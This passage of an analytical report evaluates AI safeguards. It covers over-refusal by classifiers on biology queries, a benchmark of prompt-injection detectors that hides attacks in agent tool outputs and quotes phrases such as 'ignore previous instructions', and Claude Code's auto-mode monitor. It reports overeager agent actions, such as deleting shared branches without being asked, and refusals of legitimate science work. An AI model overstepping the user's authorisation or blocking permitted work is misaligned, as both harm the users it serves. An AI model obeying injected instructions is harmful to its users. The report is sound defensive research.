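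The figure is probably lower mainly because the limit on false alarms was stricter. Both teams set their thresholds using WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Sharma and colleagues allowed up to 0.5% additional false positives on its longer conversations and up to 5% on single questions. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs to refuse 0.1%.

Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but measured from 0.073%, the drop is about 32%. The two systems in between refused less often than the final one, so adding the probe greatly reduced the compute needed for classification but did not bring refusals to their lowest level.

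Even these comparisons are loose, because the systems guarded different models and users may ask those models different things. Citing earlier evidence, the researchers argue that robustness depends mainly on the classifier rather than the model. That argument doesn't extend to refusal rates, which depend on what users ask.

The units may also differ. Sharma and colleagues sampled conversations, but the 0.05% is a share of queries, and one conversation can contain many queries.

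### The December shadow deployment

The final score's 0.05% flag rate comes from a shadow deployment between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, in which the system ran on live traffic but its verdicts didn't affect what users received. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so there was about one flag for every 110 escalations.

Cunningham and colleagues accurately call the 0.05% a flag rate. Anthropic's announcement describes it as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", and a United Nations University article describes it as a false-positive rate. Neither description follows from the published result, which doesn't include the number of flagged queries that were harmless.

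If harmful queries are rare, the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%, but the precision could be almost anything. If 50 of the 500 flags were right, precision was 10% and the false-positive rate was 0.045%. If 450 were right, precision was 90% and the false-positive rate was 0.005%. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to read a sample of the flagged exchanges. Estimating the detection rate would be harder, because it would require finding harmful exchanges among the 99.95% the system let through.

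An average over all traffic also doesn't show whose queries are flagged. Suppose 1% of queries are about advanced biology or chemistry and they account for all the flags. The overall rate would still be 0.05%, but one in 20 of those queries would be flagged.

### False alarms in biology and chemistry

Flags probably do concentrate in this way. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, though they give no figure. The second stage can correct some of these errors, but the probe also supplies 55% of the final score.

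Sharma and colleagues reported that the 2025 classifiers blocked 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam-style benchmark, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder graduate-level set. Of 1,000 ordinary user conversations about chemistry, the classifiers blocked 3.4%, in addition to the 3.6% that Claude itself refused. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on the exam questions at equal robustness, so some of the errors probably occurred because a small model couldn't handle difficult chemistry.

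Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* warns developers that the filters for that model, which the production system guards, sometimes block legitimate requests.

Researchers who use Claude for biology have measured refusals from the outside. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models from various companies on 141 protein-design prompts, written in matched sets of three that differ only in the target protein. In one set, one prompt asks for a protein that binds to a human protein, another for one that binds to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and the third for one that binds to a bacterial toxin. The models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the prompts, and the odds of refusal were about 21 times higher through Anthropic's service than elsewhere.

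The refusals seem to come largely from a filter around the model. Almost all of Anthropic's outright refusals (99.8%) carried the same policy code, and changing the model's general instructions barely affected how often it refused. Weidener and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions at separating risky targets from benign ones. It was no better at detecting the risky targets, which suggests that more harmless work was refused. But the study can't show which of Anthropic's classifiers was responsible. Its risk levels are also debatable because they depend on the target protein and not on the purpose of the work, and a protein that binds to a toxin could be the start of an antidote.

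Complaints became more serious with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model that Anthropic released in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that the company launched it with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. When a classifier fires, the system passes the request to a less capable Claude model. After a false alarm, the user therefore usually gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal.

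Independent testers soon ran into these blocks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that about 8% of the testing company Artificial Analysis's tasks were diverted, mostly science questions. Another testing company, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. In *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, Fable 5's refusals were overwhelmingly on questions about biologics, which are medicines made from biological molecules such as proteins. The classifier evidently reacted more to the subject than to signs of harmful intent.

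Heloir Yan's *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's launch figure that the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Yan objects that a session can be a short chat or an agent's run of several hours with hundreds of tool calls, so the average is a poor guide to how often long runs are interrupted.

In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution with expert advice to describe permitted uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, the retrained classifier diverted about 85% fewer biology queries to a weaker model. This is a relative reduction, not a false-positive rate. If the original classifier diverted nearly every biology query, the new one would still divert roughly 15%. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* points out that the queries still diverted include work on virology,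 toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional research and drug development.

Anthropic does not count all of these diversions as mistakes. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not meant to block. The company intends to block research that could serve both medicine and weapons, and it adds a safety margin of requests that are very likely harmless. Blocking a vaccine researcher's harmless question about a virus is therefore not a false positive if the question falls within the area Anthropic means to block. The card states that Fable 5.1 keeps Fable 5's biology safeguards. Its summary mentions fewer false positives in cybersecurity than Fable 5 had at launch, but gives no rate.

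A better classifier can only partly solve this problem, because a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack might type the same question, and nothing in the conversation proves who is asking. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program addresses this by giving vetted professionals access to models with looser biology safeguards. This brings back a form of endpoint-based judgement, since the decision now depends partly on the account, and it makes those accounts more valuable to steal.

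## Fifteen prompt-injection detectors tested on agents' tool outputs

Anthropic's classifiers guard against users who ask for harmful help. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the attack usually arrives in a tool output. The defence that needs the fewest resources is a detector, here a small classifier that checks each tool output before the agent reads it and discards whatever it flags. Claude Code's auto mode, the subject of the next section, includes a screen of this kind. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Zhuowen Liu, October 2026) tested fifteen detectors used this way. Some never flagged a harmless tool output, while one flagged more than 90% of the harmless outputs on one benchmark.

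### Detectors that react to single words

Developers trained the early detectors on collections of prompts, some ordinary and some containing attacks such as "ignore previous instructions". Many of these detectors are versions of DeBERTa, a language model small enough to run on every piece of text. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, measured about 15 milliseconds per text for one of them and almost eight seconds for GPT-4o. (This is Xiaogeng Liu, not the author of the October study.)

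Li and Liu found that the detectors had learned to rely on words like "ignore", which are common in attacks and rare in ordinary prompts, so one such word could set off an alarm. When a programmer asked whether to ignore a warning in some code, ProtectAI v2, a widely used open detector, classified the question as an attack.

To measure the problem, the researchers built a test set called NotInject. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary prompts, and kept those that ranked much higher among the attacks. GPT-4o-mini and three human reviewers removed words that had nothing to do with attacks. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the remaining words. After a check by hand, the set had 339 sentences, 113 for each word count.

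The first version of Prompt Guard, Meta's detector, flagged 99.1% of the 339 harmless sentences. ProtectAI v2 flagged 43.4%, and LakeraGuard, a commercial product, flagged 12.4%. The researchers chose words likely to trigger false positives, so these rates don't represent everyday use. A detector that rarely flags anything also scores well on this test. Llama Guard 3 flagged only one of the sentences, but it caught only 28% of attacks in a separate test.

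Li and Liu tried to fix this by finding the detector's shortcuts and training them away. They fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged had to be a shortcut. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences using these tokens, added the sentences to the training data, and retrained the detector from scratch. The share of NotInject sentences it flagged fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and its detection rate rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%. Part of the improvement comes from the similarity between the added training sentences and the test sentences, which the same model wrote in much the same way. The detector is now called PIGuard, after the paper Li, Liu and colleagues published on it, *PIGuard* (2025).

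Trigger words are a smaller problem for newer models. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the worst affected of several recent guard models flagged 1.8% of the NotInject sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three.

### The case for testing at a low false-positive rate

A detector gives each text a score between 0 and 1 and flags it if the score passes a threshold, usually 0.5. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more attacks through. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) argued that developers should first choose a tolerable false-positive rate, then set the threshold to meet it, and then measure how many attacks the detector catches. Their reason was the base-rate problem that Axelsson had described for intrusion detection.

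On the researchers' benchmark, Prompt Guard caught 22.8% of injections at its default threshold and flagged 2.9% of harmless texts. The researchers doubted that any company would accept a detector that wrongly blocks 3% of harmless use. With the threshold set to 0.99988 to reduce the false-positive rate to 1%, Prompt Guard caught 12.8% of injections. Meta had reported 71% at the same false-positive rate on its own data.

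The usual summary score is the probability that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless text. It averages over all thresholds, including those nobody would use, so it can obscure how well a detector performs at a low false-positive rate. Prompt Guard had the best summary score of the existing detectors, 0.874, compared with 0.765 for InjecGuard. But at a 1% false-positive rate, InjecGuard caught 20.4% of injections and Prompt Guard caught 12.8%.

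Jacob and colleagues also trained a detector with 8 billion parameters. It caught 94.8% of injections at a 1% false-positive rate and 65.3% at 0.1%. They set the thresholds on the test data, which they later regretted because a company would have to choose a threshold before seeing its traffic. They left out tool calls, so their results cover chat messages and single documents but not the tool outputs that an agent's detector has to screen.

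### Replaying the right tool calls

A company choosing a detector for an agent had little other evidence to use. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* (2025) recommended PIGuard after a test on BIPIA, a benchmark by Yi, Xie and colleagues (2023) that hides attacks in emails, tables and other outside content. PIGuard caught 96% of the injections in emails and 94% of those in tables. But the harmless half of the test contained only chat prompts, so it did not measure how often PIGuard would flag a harmless email or table. The published precision figures imply that PIGuard flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts.

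Liu took harmless examples of tool outputs from two benchmarks that simulate an agent's working environment. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 97 tasks involving office work, Slack messages, travel bookings and banking. τ-bench simulates customer service at a shop and an airline. Both include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task.

Liu ran these calls without a language model and recorded what the tools returned. Nobody had planted any injections in the data, so every output was harmless. The replay produced 339 outputs for AgentDojo's 97 tasks (the match with NotInject's 339 sentences is a coincidence) and 1,533 outputs for 675 tasks from τ-bench.

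For the attacks, Liu put malicious instructions in every place where AgentDojo lets an outsider write, such as the description of a calendar event, and replayed the same calls. Any output that differed from the clean run counted as injected. An earlier attempt had searched the outputs for the exact text of the attack, but AgentDojo breaks long text into new lines when it formats an output, so the search labelled every output with one common attack as harmless. A detector that caught those attacks would have appeared to raise false alarms.

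τ-bench has no places for an outsider to write, so Liu added attacks to the names of products, which a seller on a marketplace might control. The attacks came from InjecAgent, another benchmark.

The study is a single-author preprint. Liu states that Claude wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the manuscript under Liu's direction. The code is public, and the main AgentDojo percentages convert to whole numbers of outputs and tasks, as they should, but neither fact replaces an independent replication.

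### A password message that stops a task

In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a one-line record with the message "Password updated." PIGuard scores this record 1.00, the highest possible, and flags it as an injection. If the detector discards the output, the agent can't confirm that the password changed, and if the detector halts the agent, the bill goes unpaid.

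Liu therefore counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of its outputs. This may be stricter than practice, since an agent could carry on without a discarded confirmation, but it measures disruption in whole tasks, which users notice. A higher threshold would not unblock this task. Hugging Face's *PIGuard onnx* page, for a repackaged version of the detector, advises blocking only at 0.9 or above because the default blocks too much harmless text, but the password message scores above 0.9 too.

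The table shows seven of the fifteen detectors. The false-positive figures use each detector's default threshold, and the detection figures use a threshold that gives 1% false positives on each benchmark.

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged, AgentDojo | Tasks blocked, AgentDojo | Harmless outputs flagged, τ-bench | Injections caught, AgentDojo | Injections caught, τ-bench | Injections caught, BIPIA |
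|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
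| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

Error rates on ordinary text do not predict these results. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails. The tool outputs it flagged contained no instructions, so trigger words in the usual sense did not cause its false alarms.

Formatting seems to explain many of the errors. AgentDojo returns its records in YAML, a text format in which a label precedes each value. When Liu removed the labels, PIGuard's false-positive rate on one set of outputs fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and PIGuard still caught about as many injections. Length can also matter. *PIShield* (2025) reports extremely high false-positive rates for three other detectors on long harmless documents.

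Detectors with many false alarms on AgentDojo tended to have many on τ-bench as well. The rank correlation was 0.67, so roughly five out of six pairs of detectors ranked in the same order on both. The false-alarm rates were much less stable. Prismor's rose from 6.5% on AgentDojo to 46.2% on τ-bench, and the first Prompt Guard's fell from 31.9% to 4.8%. Real web pages and database responses are messier than either simulation, so the ranking is more likely than any particular percentage to hold in a live system.

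The false-positive rates of zero are also uncertain. Horizon-Labs flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 harmless outputs, which is compatible with a true rate of almost 0.9%. On the larger set from τ-bench, it flagged 0.7%, or about 11 outputs.

### From flagged outputs to blocked tasks

AgentDojo's 97 tasks have 339 outputs, or about 3.5 each. If false alarms were independent, a detector that flags 30.1% of outputs would flag none in about 29% of tasks (0.699^3.5) and block the other 71%. ProtectAI v2 blocked 69.1%, close to that estimate. PIGuard flags outputs at nearly the same rate, so its estimate is also about 71%, but it blocked only 59.8%.

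ProtectAI v2 wrongly flagged 102 outputs across 67 tasks, while PIGuard wrongly flagged 100 across 58. PIGuard's false alarms were more concentrated, and by Liu's count a second false alarm in the same task does no further damage. They were probably concentrated because an agent often calls the same tool several times in a task and gets outputs with the same labels and layout. A detector that reacts to the layout will tend to flag all of them or none. Tasks also vary in length, which alone would make the true share of tasks with a false alarm somewhat lower than an estimate based on average task length.

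τ-bench tasks had about 2.3 outputs each. If alarms were independent across outputs, ProtectAI v2 would block 92% of tasks and PIGuard 23%. They blocked 80.3% and 20.9%, so here ProtectAI v2's alarms were the ones that bunched in the same tasks. The bunching evidently depends on the agent's tools as well as on the detector.

In experiments with a live agent, adding a detector also sharply reduced the number of tasks completed. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), an agent running on GPT-4o completed 60.9% of AgentDojo's tasks while under attack, but only 32.0% once the researchers added an injection detector. Some of that loss came from correct alarms, because discarding a poisoned email also discards whatever the task needed from it. However, Debenedetti and colleagues found that a detector reduced the attackers' success rate to 8%.

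### Good on one benchmark, poor on the next

At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73.1% of AgentDojo's injections and raised false alarms on 20.0% of the harmless outputs. With the threshold raised to allow only 1% false alarms, it caught 2.1% of the injections. Harmless records such as the password message score as high as the attacks, so a threshold high enough to avoid flagging them also misses nearly all the attacks. On BIPIA, PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections at the same 1% false-alarm rate.

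PIGuard's training data accounts for most of this gap. Liu found 1,116 labelled BIPIA inputs in the data, which PIGuard's developers had published. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, and none of the test attacks appeared in PIGuard's data. PIGuard was still trained on the same kinds of emails and tables, with attacks from the same source inserted in the same way. This is normal practice in machine learning, but it makes the score weak evidence of how well PIGuard detects attacks in other forms of text.

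The attacks on τ-bench provided a cleaner comparison. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool outputs containing attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those containing the other nine. Nine attacks is a small sample, but there is no sign that training on an attack's wording helped when the surrounding text was different.

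The same explanation fits Horizon-Labs, which had the best detection rate on both agent benchmarks. Its developers trained it on instructions planted in documents and tool responses, and Liu found no text from any of the three benchmarks in the five relevant sources. However, Liu could search only for exact copies, and only these two detectors have enough published data to audit. Prompt Guard 2's results are harder to explain, because it did well on both agent benchmarks although its documentation mentions no training on tool outputs.

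The detectors' rankings by detection rate were barely correlated across benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. With fifteen detectors, a correlation of 0.28 could easily be due to chance.

Liu set each 1% threshold on the same harmless outputs used to score the detector, as Jacob and colleagues had done, which makes the detection rates look better than they would be in use. AgentDojo also provided very few outputs for setting the threshold. Its 585 harmless outputs were almost certainly 195 different outputs, each repeated for three attack templates, because an output counted as harmless only if it matched the clean run. A 1% false-alarm rate allows only one or two of these 195 to be wrongly flagged, which makes some results unstable. For one of the language models Liu tested as a judge, the 95% interval for detection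 ran from 27% to 75%. PIGuard's interval was 0% to 4.4%, so its poor result is more certain.

Those 195 outputs are the ones in which an outsider could not write anything, so they also leave out the hardest harmless cases. The other 144 clean outputs contain ordinary emails, reviews and event descriptions. PIGuard's published rates imply that it flagged about 42% of those 144, twice its rate on the 195. A threshold that gives 1% false alarms in Liu's detection test could therefore give more in use.

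The table also doesn't show what share of injections Prompt Guard 2 would catch at its default threshold. Its 0.6% false-positive rate was measured at that threshold, but its 69.4% detection rate was measured at one that allows 1% false positives, so the default would presumably catch fewer injections. All the attacks were fixed texts from published benchmarks. An adaptive attacker, who rewrites an attack until the detector misses it, would lower every detection rate.

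### Telling the detector what the user asked for

Most of the fifteen detectors see only the tool output. Liu tested whether adding the user's request would help.

Liu tested two general-purpose language models, Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), as judges. Liu gave each judge the user's request and one tool output, and asked whether the output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. At a 1% false-positive rate, the judges caught between 54% and 78% of injections on the two agent benchmarks, well above most of the older detectors but below Horizon-Labs, a much smaller model. At a 50% threshold, they blocked 9.0% and 9.6% of τ-bench's harmless tasks.

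This is encouraging for models that nobody had trained for the job, and Llama can't have memorised the attacks because its training data ended before AgentDojo appeared. But Liu gives no results for the same judges without the request, so we can't tell how much the context helped. Their success may come from their general ability to understand text.

The wording of the question also limited what the judges caught. The question was about actions, such as forwarding a file, but some BIPIA attacks only change how the model answers, for example by making it reply in code. The Qwen judge caught 1% of these attacks, while Sheltron caught 87%.

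Sheltron, a detector released in 2026, was the only one of the fifteen that could take the user's request as an additional input. It performed worse with the request. Its false-positive rate on τ-bench rose from 4.4% to 69.7%, and the share of blocked tasks rose from 6.7% to 85.0%. At a 1% false-positive rate on AgentDojo, it caught 9.0% of injections with the request and 20.1% without it. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so its developers may never have trained it on such inputs. The result suggests that adding context can hurt a detector that hasn't learned to use it, but doesn't show that context is useless.

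A simpler kind of context, a label stating where a text comes from, greatly reduced Sheltron's false alarms. It flagged 85.6% of τ-bench's harmless outputs when they were labelled "other", but only 4.4% when they were labelled as tool results. On AgentDojo, the same change cut false alarms from 28.6% to 10.6%. The label did not consistently make Sheltron better at telling attacks from harmless outputs. At a 1% false-positive rate, detection rose from 92.3% to 95.2% on τ-bench but fell from 30.3% to 20.1% on AgentDojo. Developers always know which texts are tool outputs, so they can supply the label without extra effort.

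### AlignSentinel: harmless instructions as a separate class

In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to compare a text with the user's request. They start with a type of false alarm that Liu's test largely omits. Suppose a writing assistant calls a grammar checker, which returns "use active voice for clarity". A detector that treats every instruction in a tool output as an attack will flag this, even though the user wants the assistant to follow it.

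AlignSentinel therefore sorts tool outputs into three classes: those with instructions that conflict with the user's task, those with instructions that serve it, and those with no instructions. It treats only the conflicting ones as attacks. The researchers found that training with three classes worked better than training with just "attack" and "harmless", probably because helpful and hostile instructions can use very similar words.

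The detector compares the texts using attention weights rather than their wording. These weights are numbers a language model computes to set how much each token draws on every earlier token. The researchers observed that a tool output's tokens draw less on the user's request when the output contains an injected instruction that conflicts with that request.

A model computes many sets of attention weights, one for each "head" in each of its layers. Write *z*(*i*, *j*) for the list of weights from token *i* of the tool output to token *j* of the request, with one number per head and layer. If the output has *m* tokens and the request has *n*, the simpler version of AlignSentinel averages all these lists:

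*z̄* = (1 / *mn*) × Σ *z*(*i*, *j*)

A small neural network then turns *z̄* into probabilities for the three classes. For a tool output of 200 tokens and a request of 20, *z̄* is the average of 4,000 lists, so the effect of a short hostile sentence could be lost. The better version passes each list through the early layers of the network before averaging, so an unusual pattern in a few token pairs is more likely to affect the result.

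On the researchers' own benchmark, with Qwen3-8B as the underlying model, this version averaged 1% false positives and missed 2% of injections in tool outputs. Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms there but missed between 70% and 100% of the injections, depending on the domain. Its detection rate was 69.4% in Liu's study, which used different attacks and thresholds. AgentDojo's attacks often contain phrases such as "ignore your previous instructions", which may be easier for Prompt Guard 2 to recognise than a plain request that conflicts with the task.

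AlignSentinel's figures deserve the same suspicion as PIGuard's on BIPIA, because GPT-4o wrote both the training and test examples, though for different simulated agents. Two other tests provide better evidence than the main result. A detector trained on four domains, including coding and shopping, missed only about 1% of injections in four others. AlignSentinel also made almost no errors on tool outputs from IHEval, another group's benchmark, but IHEval contains only a few types of injected prompt.

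AlignSentinel needs the model's attention weights, which a company can read if it runs an open model itself but not if it pays for access to a closed one. An LLM judge needs only the text of the request and the output, so a company can use one with any agent. Liu did not test AlignSentinel on the replayed outputs, and it is unclear how it would classify a bare confirmation like "Password updated."

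## Claude Code's auto mode: checking each action against the user's request

The detectors in Liu's test screen what an agent reads. Claude Code, the coding agent that set off some of Sophos's rules, also has its actions checked. In auto mode, a second language model compares each risky action with the user's request and blocks any that the request doesn't cover. Anthropic built this check to replace human reviewers, who were approving nearly everything.

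### Why people approve almost everything

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. It describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve after enough prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the acceptance rate had reached 97% by August 2026.

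Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Their other choices are better evidence of how carefully they review. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they read at least some of what it shows them. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

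Switching the checks off leaves no protection. A sandbox is safer because it isolates the agent from the rest of the computer. However, someone has to configure it for each new capability, and a task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Anthropic presents auto mode as a middle ground between manual review and no checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a research preview on 24 March. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August, and by November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

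Anthropic tuned auto mode mainly to catch honest mistakes and overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would have approved. In one incident Anthropic logged, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, some kept only on the developer's machine and others on a server shared with colleagues. Claude listed the shared branches, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. No attacker was involved, and the deletion was clearly related to the request, which makes this kind of error hard to detect. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a paper by researchers outside Anthropic, tests for such errors by giving agents 500 harmless tasks containing traps and measuring the share of runs in which an agent sets off at least one.

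### Which actions skip review

Most tool calls never reach the classifier. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and search, run immediately. Calls that match a rule the user has written also run immediately, unless the rule is broad enough to allow any code. For example, auto mode suspends a rule that permits every Python command, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise bypass the check.

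Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review. Anthropic allows this because developers can inspect the edits later with version control, which records every change to the code. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

A separate detector scans tool outputs for prompt injections before the agent reads them. When it finds one, it passes the output on with a warning to treat the content as suspect and keep to the user's request. A false alarm is therefore less disruptive than in the setup Liu assumed, where the agent could lose its confirmation that a password had changed. Anthropic gives no error rates for this detector.

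### What the classifier reads

The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the system removes everything else the agent wrote and everything the tools returned.

Anthropic removes the agent's own text from the classifier's input so that the classifier judges the action itself and the agent's arguments can't persuade it to make a bad decision. Before deleting a branch, for example, an agent might write that the user implicitly approved this earlier, or that the branch is certainly its own.

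Removing the tool outputs protects the classifier from injected instructions that may have fooled the agent. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent tries to do so. The classifier doesn't receive the file, but it can still detect that the user didn't ask the agent to send passwords there.

The disadvantage is that the classifier can't determine where a detail came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't distinguish an ID the agent found in a list of the user's jobs from one the agent made up.

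Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's text and the tool outputs made it worse at catching overeager actions. Showing it only the tool calls gave the fewest misses but many more false alarms, because without the user's messages it blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty rules on what to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, disabling logs or putting code into live use without review. Exceptions cover routine work like installing packages that the project already lists. If neither the rules nor the exceptions settle a case, the classifier checks what the user authorised, and it treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. For example, "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a bulk deletion. The classifier is also instructed to judge a command by what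 it does. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should assess the script's contents, which it can see because writing the file was a tool call.

By August, Anthropic had given the classifier additional facts that come from neither the agent's text nor the tool outputs. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, the system gives the classifier the current state of the repository (the folder that holds the project and its history). The system also checks whether the destination of an upload is public or private.

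### Two stages, and what happens after a refusal

The classifier is a cascade like Anthropic's exchange classifiers, except that both stages use the same model and the same input. In the first stage, the model answers only yes or no and is told to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it reasons through the case in the second stage before deciding. The second stage reuses most of the first stage's computation because only the final instruction differs.

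When the system blocks an action, it tells the agent why and instructs it to find a safer way instead of working around the block. In the branch example, the agent could ask which branches the user meant. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and asks the user. If the agent is running without a user interface, the system ends the process instead.

Subagents, which are helper agents that do part of a task, need extra checks. A subagent receives its instructions from the main agent, and the classifier that monitors it would treat these as the user's request. An overeager main agent could therefore authorise its own idea by delegating it. To prevent this, the classifier reviews the assignment before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the assignment with the user's messages. When the subagent finishes, the classifier also reviews its actions, in case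 the subagent was hijacked by something it read, and adds a warning to the results if necessary.

### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data:

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
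| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cancels about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, reducing them from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless calls. But as cascades usually do, it also loses some correct detections, releasing about 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the leaks that the first stage had caught.

The second stage misses some dangerous calls that the first would catch, but it is still worthwhile if dangerous actions are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 reviewed calls are dangerous, an invented rate because Anthropic doesn't publish one. The first stage alone would catch about 93 of them and block about 8,500 harmless calls, so about 1% of the blocked calls would be dangerous. With both stages, the classifier would catch 83 and block 400 harmless calls, raising that share to 17%.

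Even a 0.4% false-alarm rate adds up over a long session. If a harmless session has 200 reviewed calls and errors are independent, the chance of no false alarm is 0.996^200, or about 45%, so about 55% of such sessions would have at least one. The true share is probably lower, because an agent whose command is blocked often tries something similar and gets blocked again, which concentrates the false alarms in fewer sessions.

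Most of these wrong blocks make the agent retry once. If errors were independent, a session would need about 5,000 reviewed calls to accumulate 20, and three in a row would almost never occur. A harmless session is more likely to reach the limit through repeated errors on similar commands.

The 0.4% also depends on how Anthropic labelled the 10,000 calls, which it doesn't explain. If it assumed that all of them were harmless, 0.4% is the share of all calls that were flagged, and the actual false-positive rate is slightly lower. The calls also came from Anthropic employees, whose projects and habits may differ from those of other users.

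The 17% is much less certain because it corresponds to 9 misses in 52 actions, which is compatible with a true miss rate from about 9% to 30%. (The first stage's 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 52 actions, so it may be an average over several runs.) The sample is also selective, because it contains actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards and leaves out any that nobody noticed.

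Anthropic examined the misses and found that the classifier usually detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every attempt did more harm than good.

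### 1,053 testers and the classifier

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with human reviewers. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

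The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change with session length.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. Both blocked 137 commands, and neither blocked the other 110. Using both checks together would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone, so human review of this kind adds almost nothing to the classifier.

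The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. Developers protecting their own projects might be more careful, though people who know they are in a study may pay more attention than usual. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", which probably made them easier for the classifier to catch than overeager actions that resemble what the user wanted.

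The study gives no false-positive rate for either side, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Auto mode's false-positive rate of 0.4% at launch suggests that it was far from blocking everything, but Anthropic had since changed the classifier and published no new rate with the August results.

Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of session transcripts at Gusto, a payroll and software company, contained at least one refusal. She presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. The figure alone doesn't show that, because at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, about 10% of harmless sessions would contain a refusal if each had just 26 reviewed calls.

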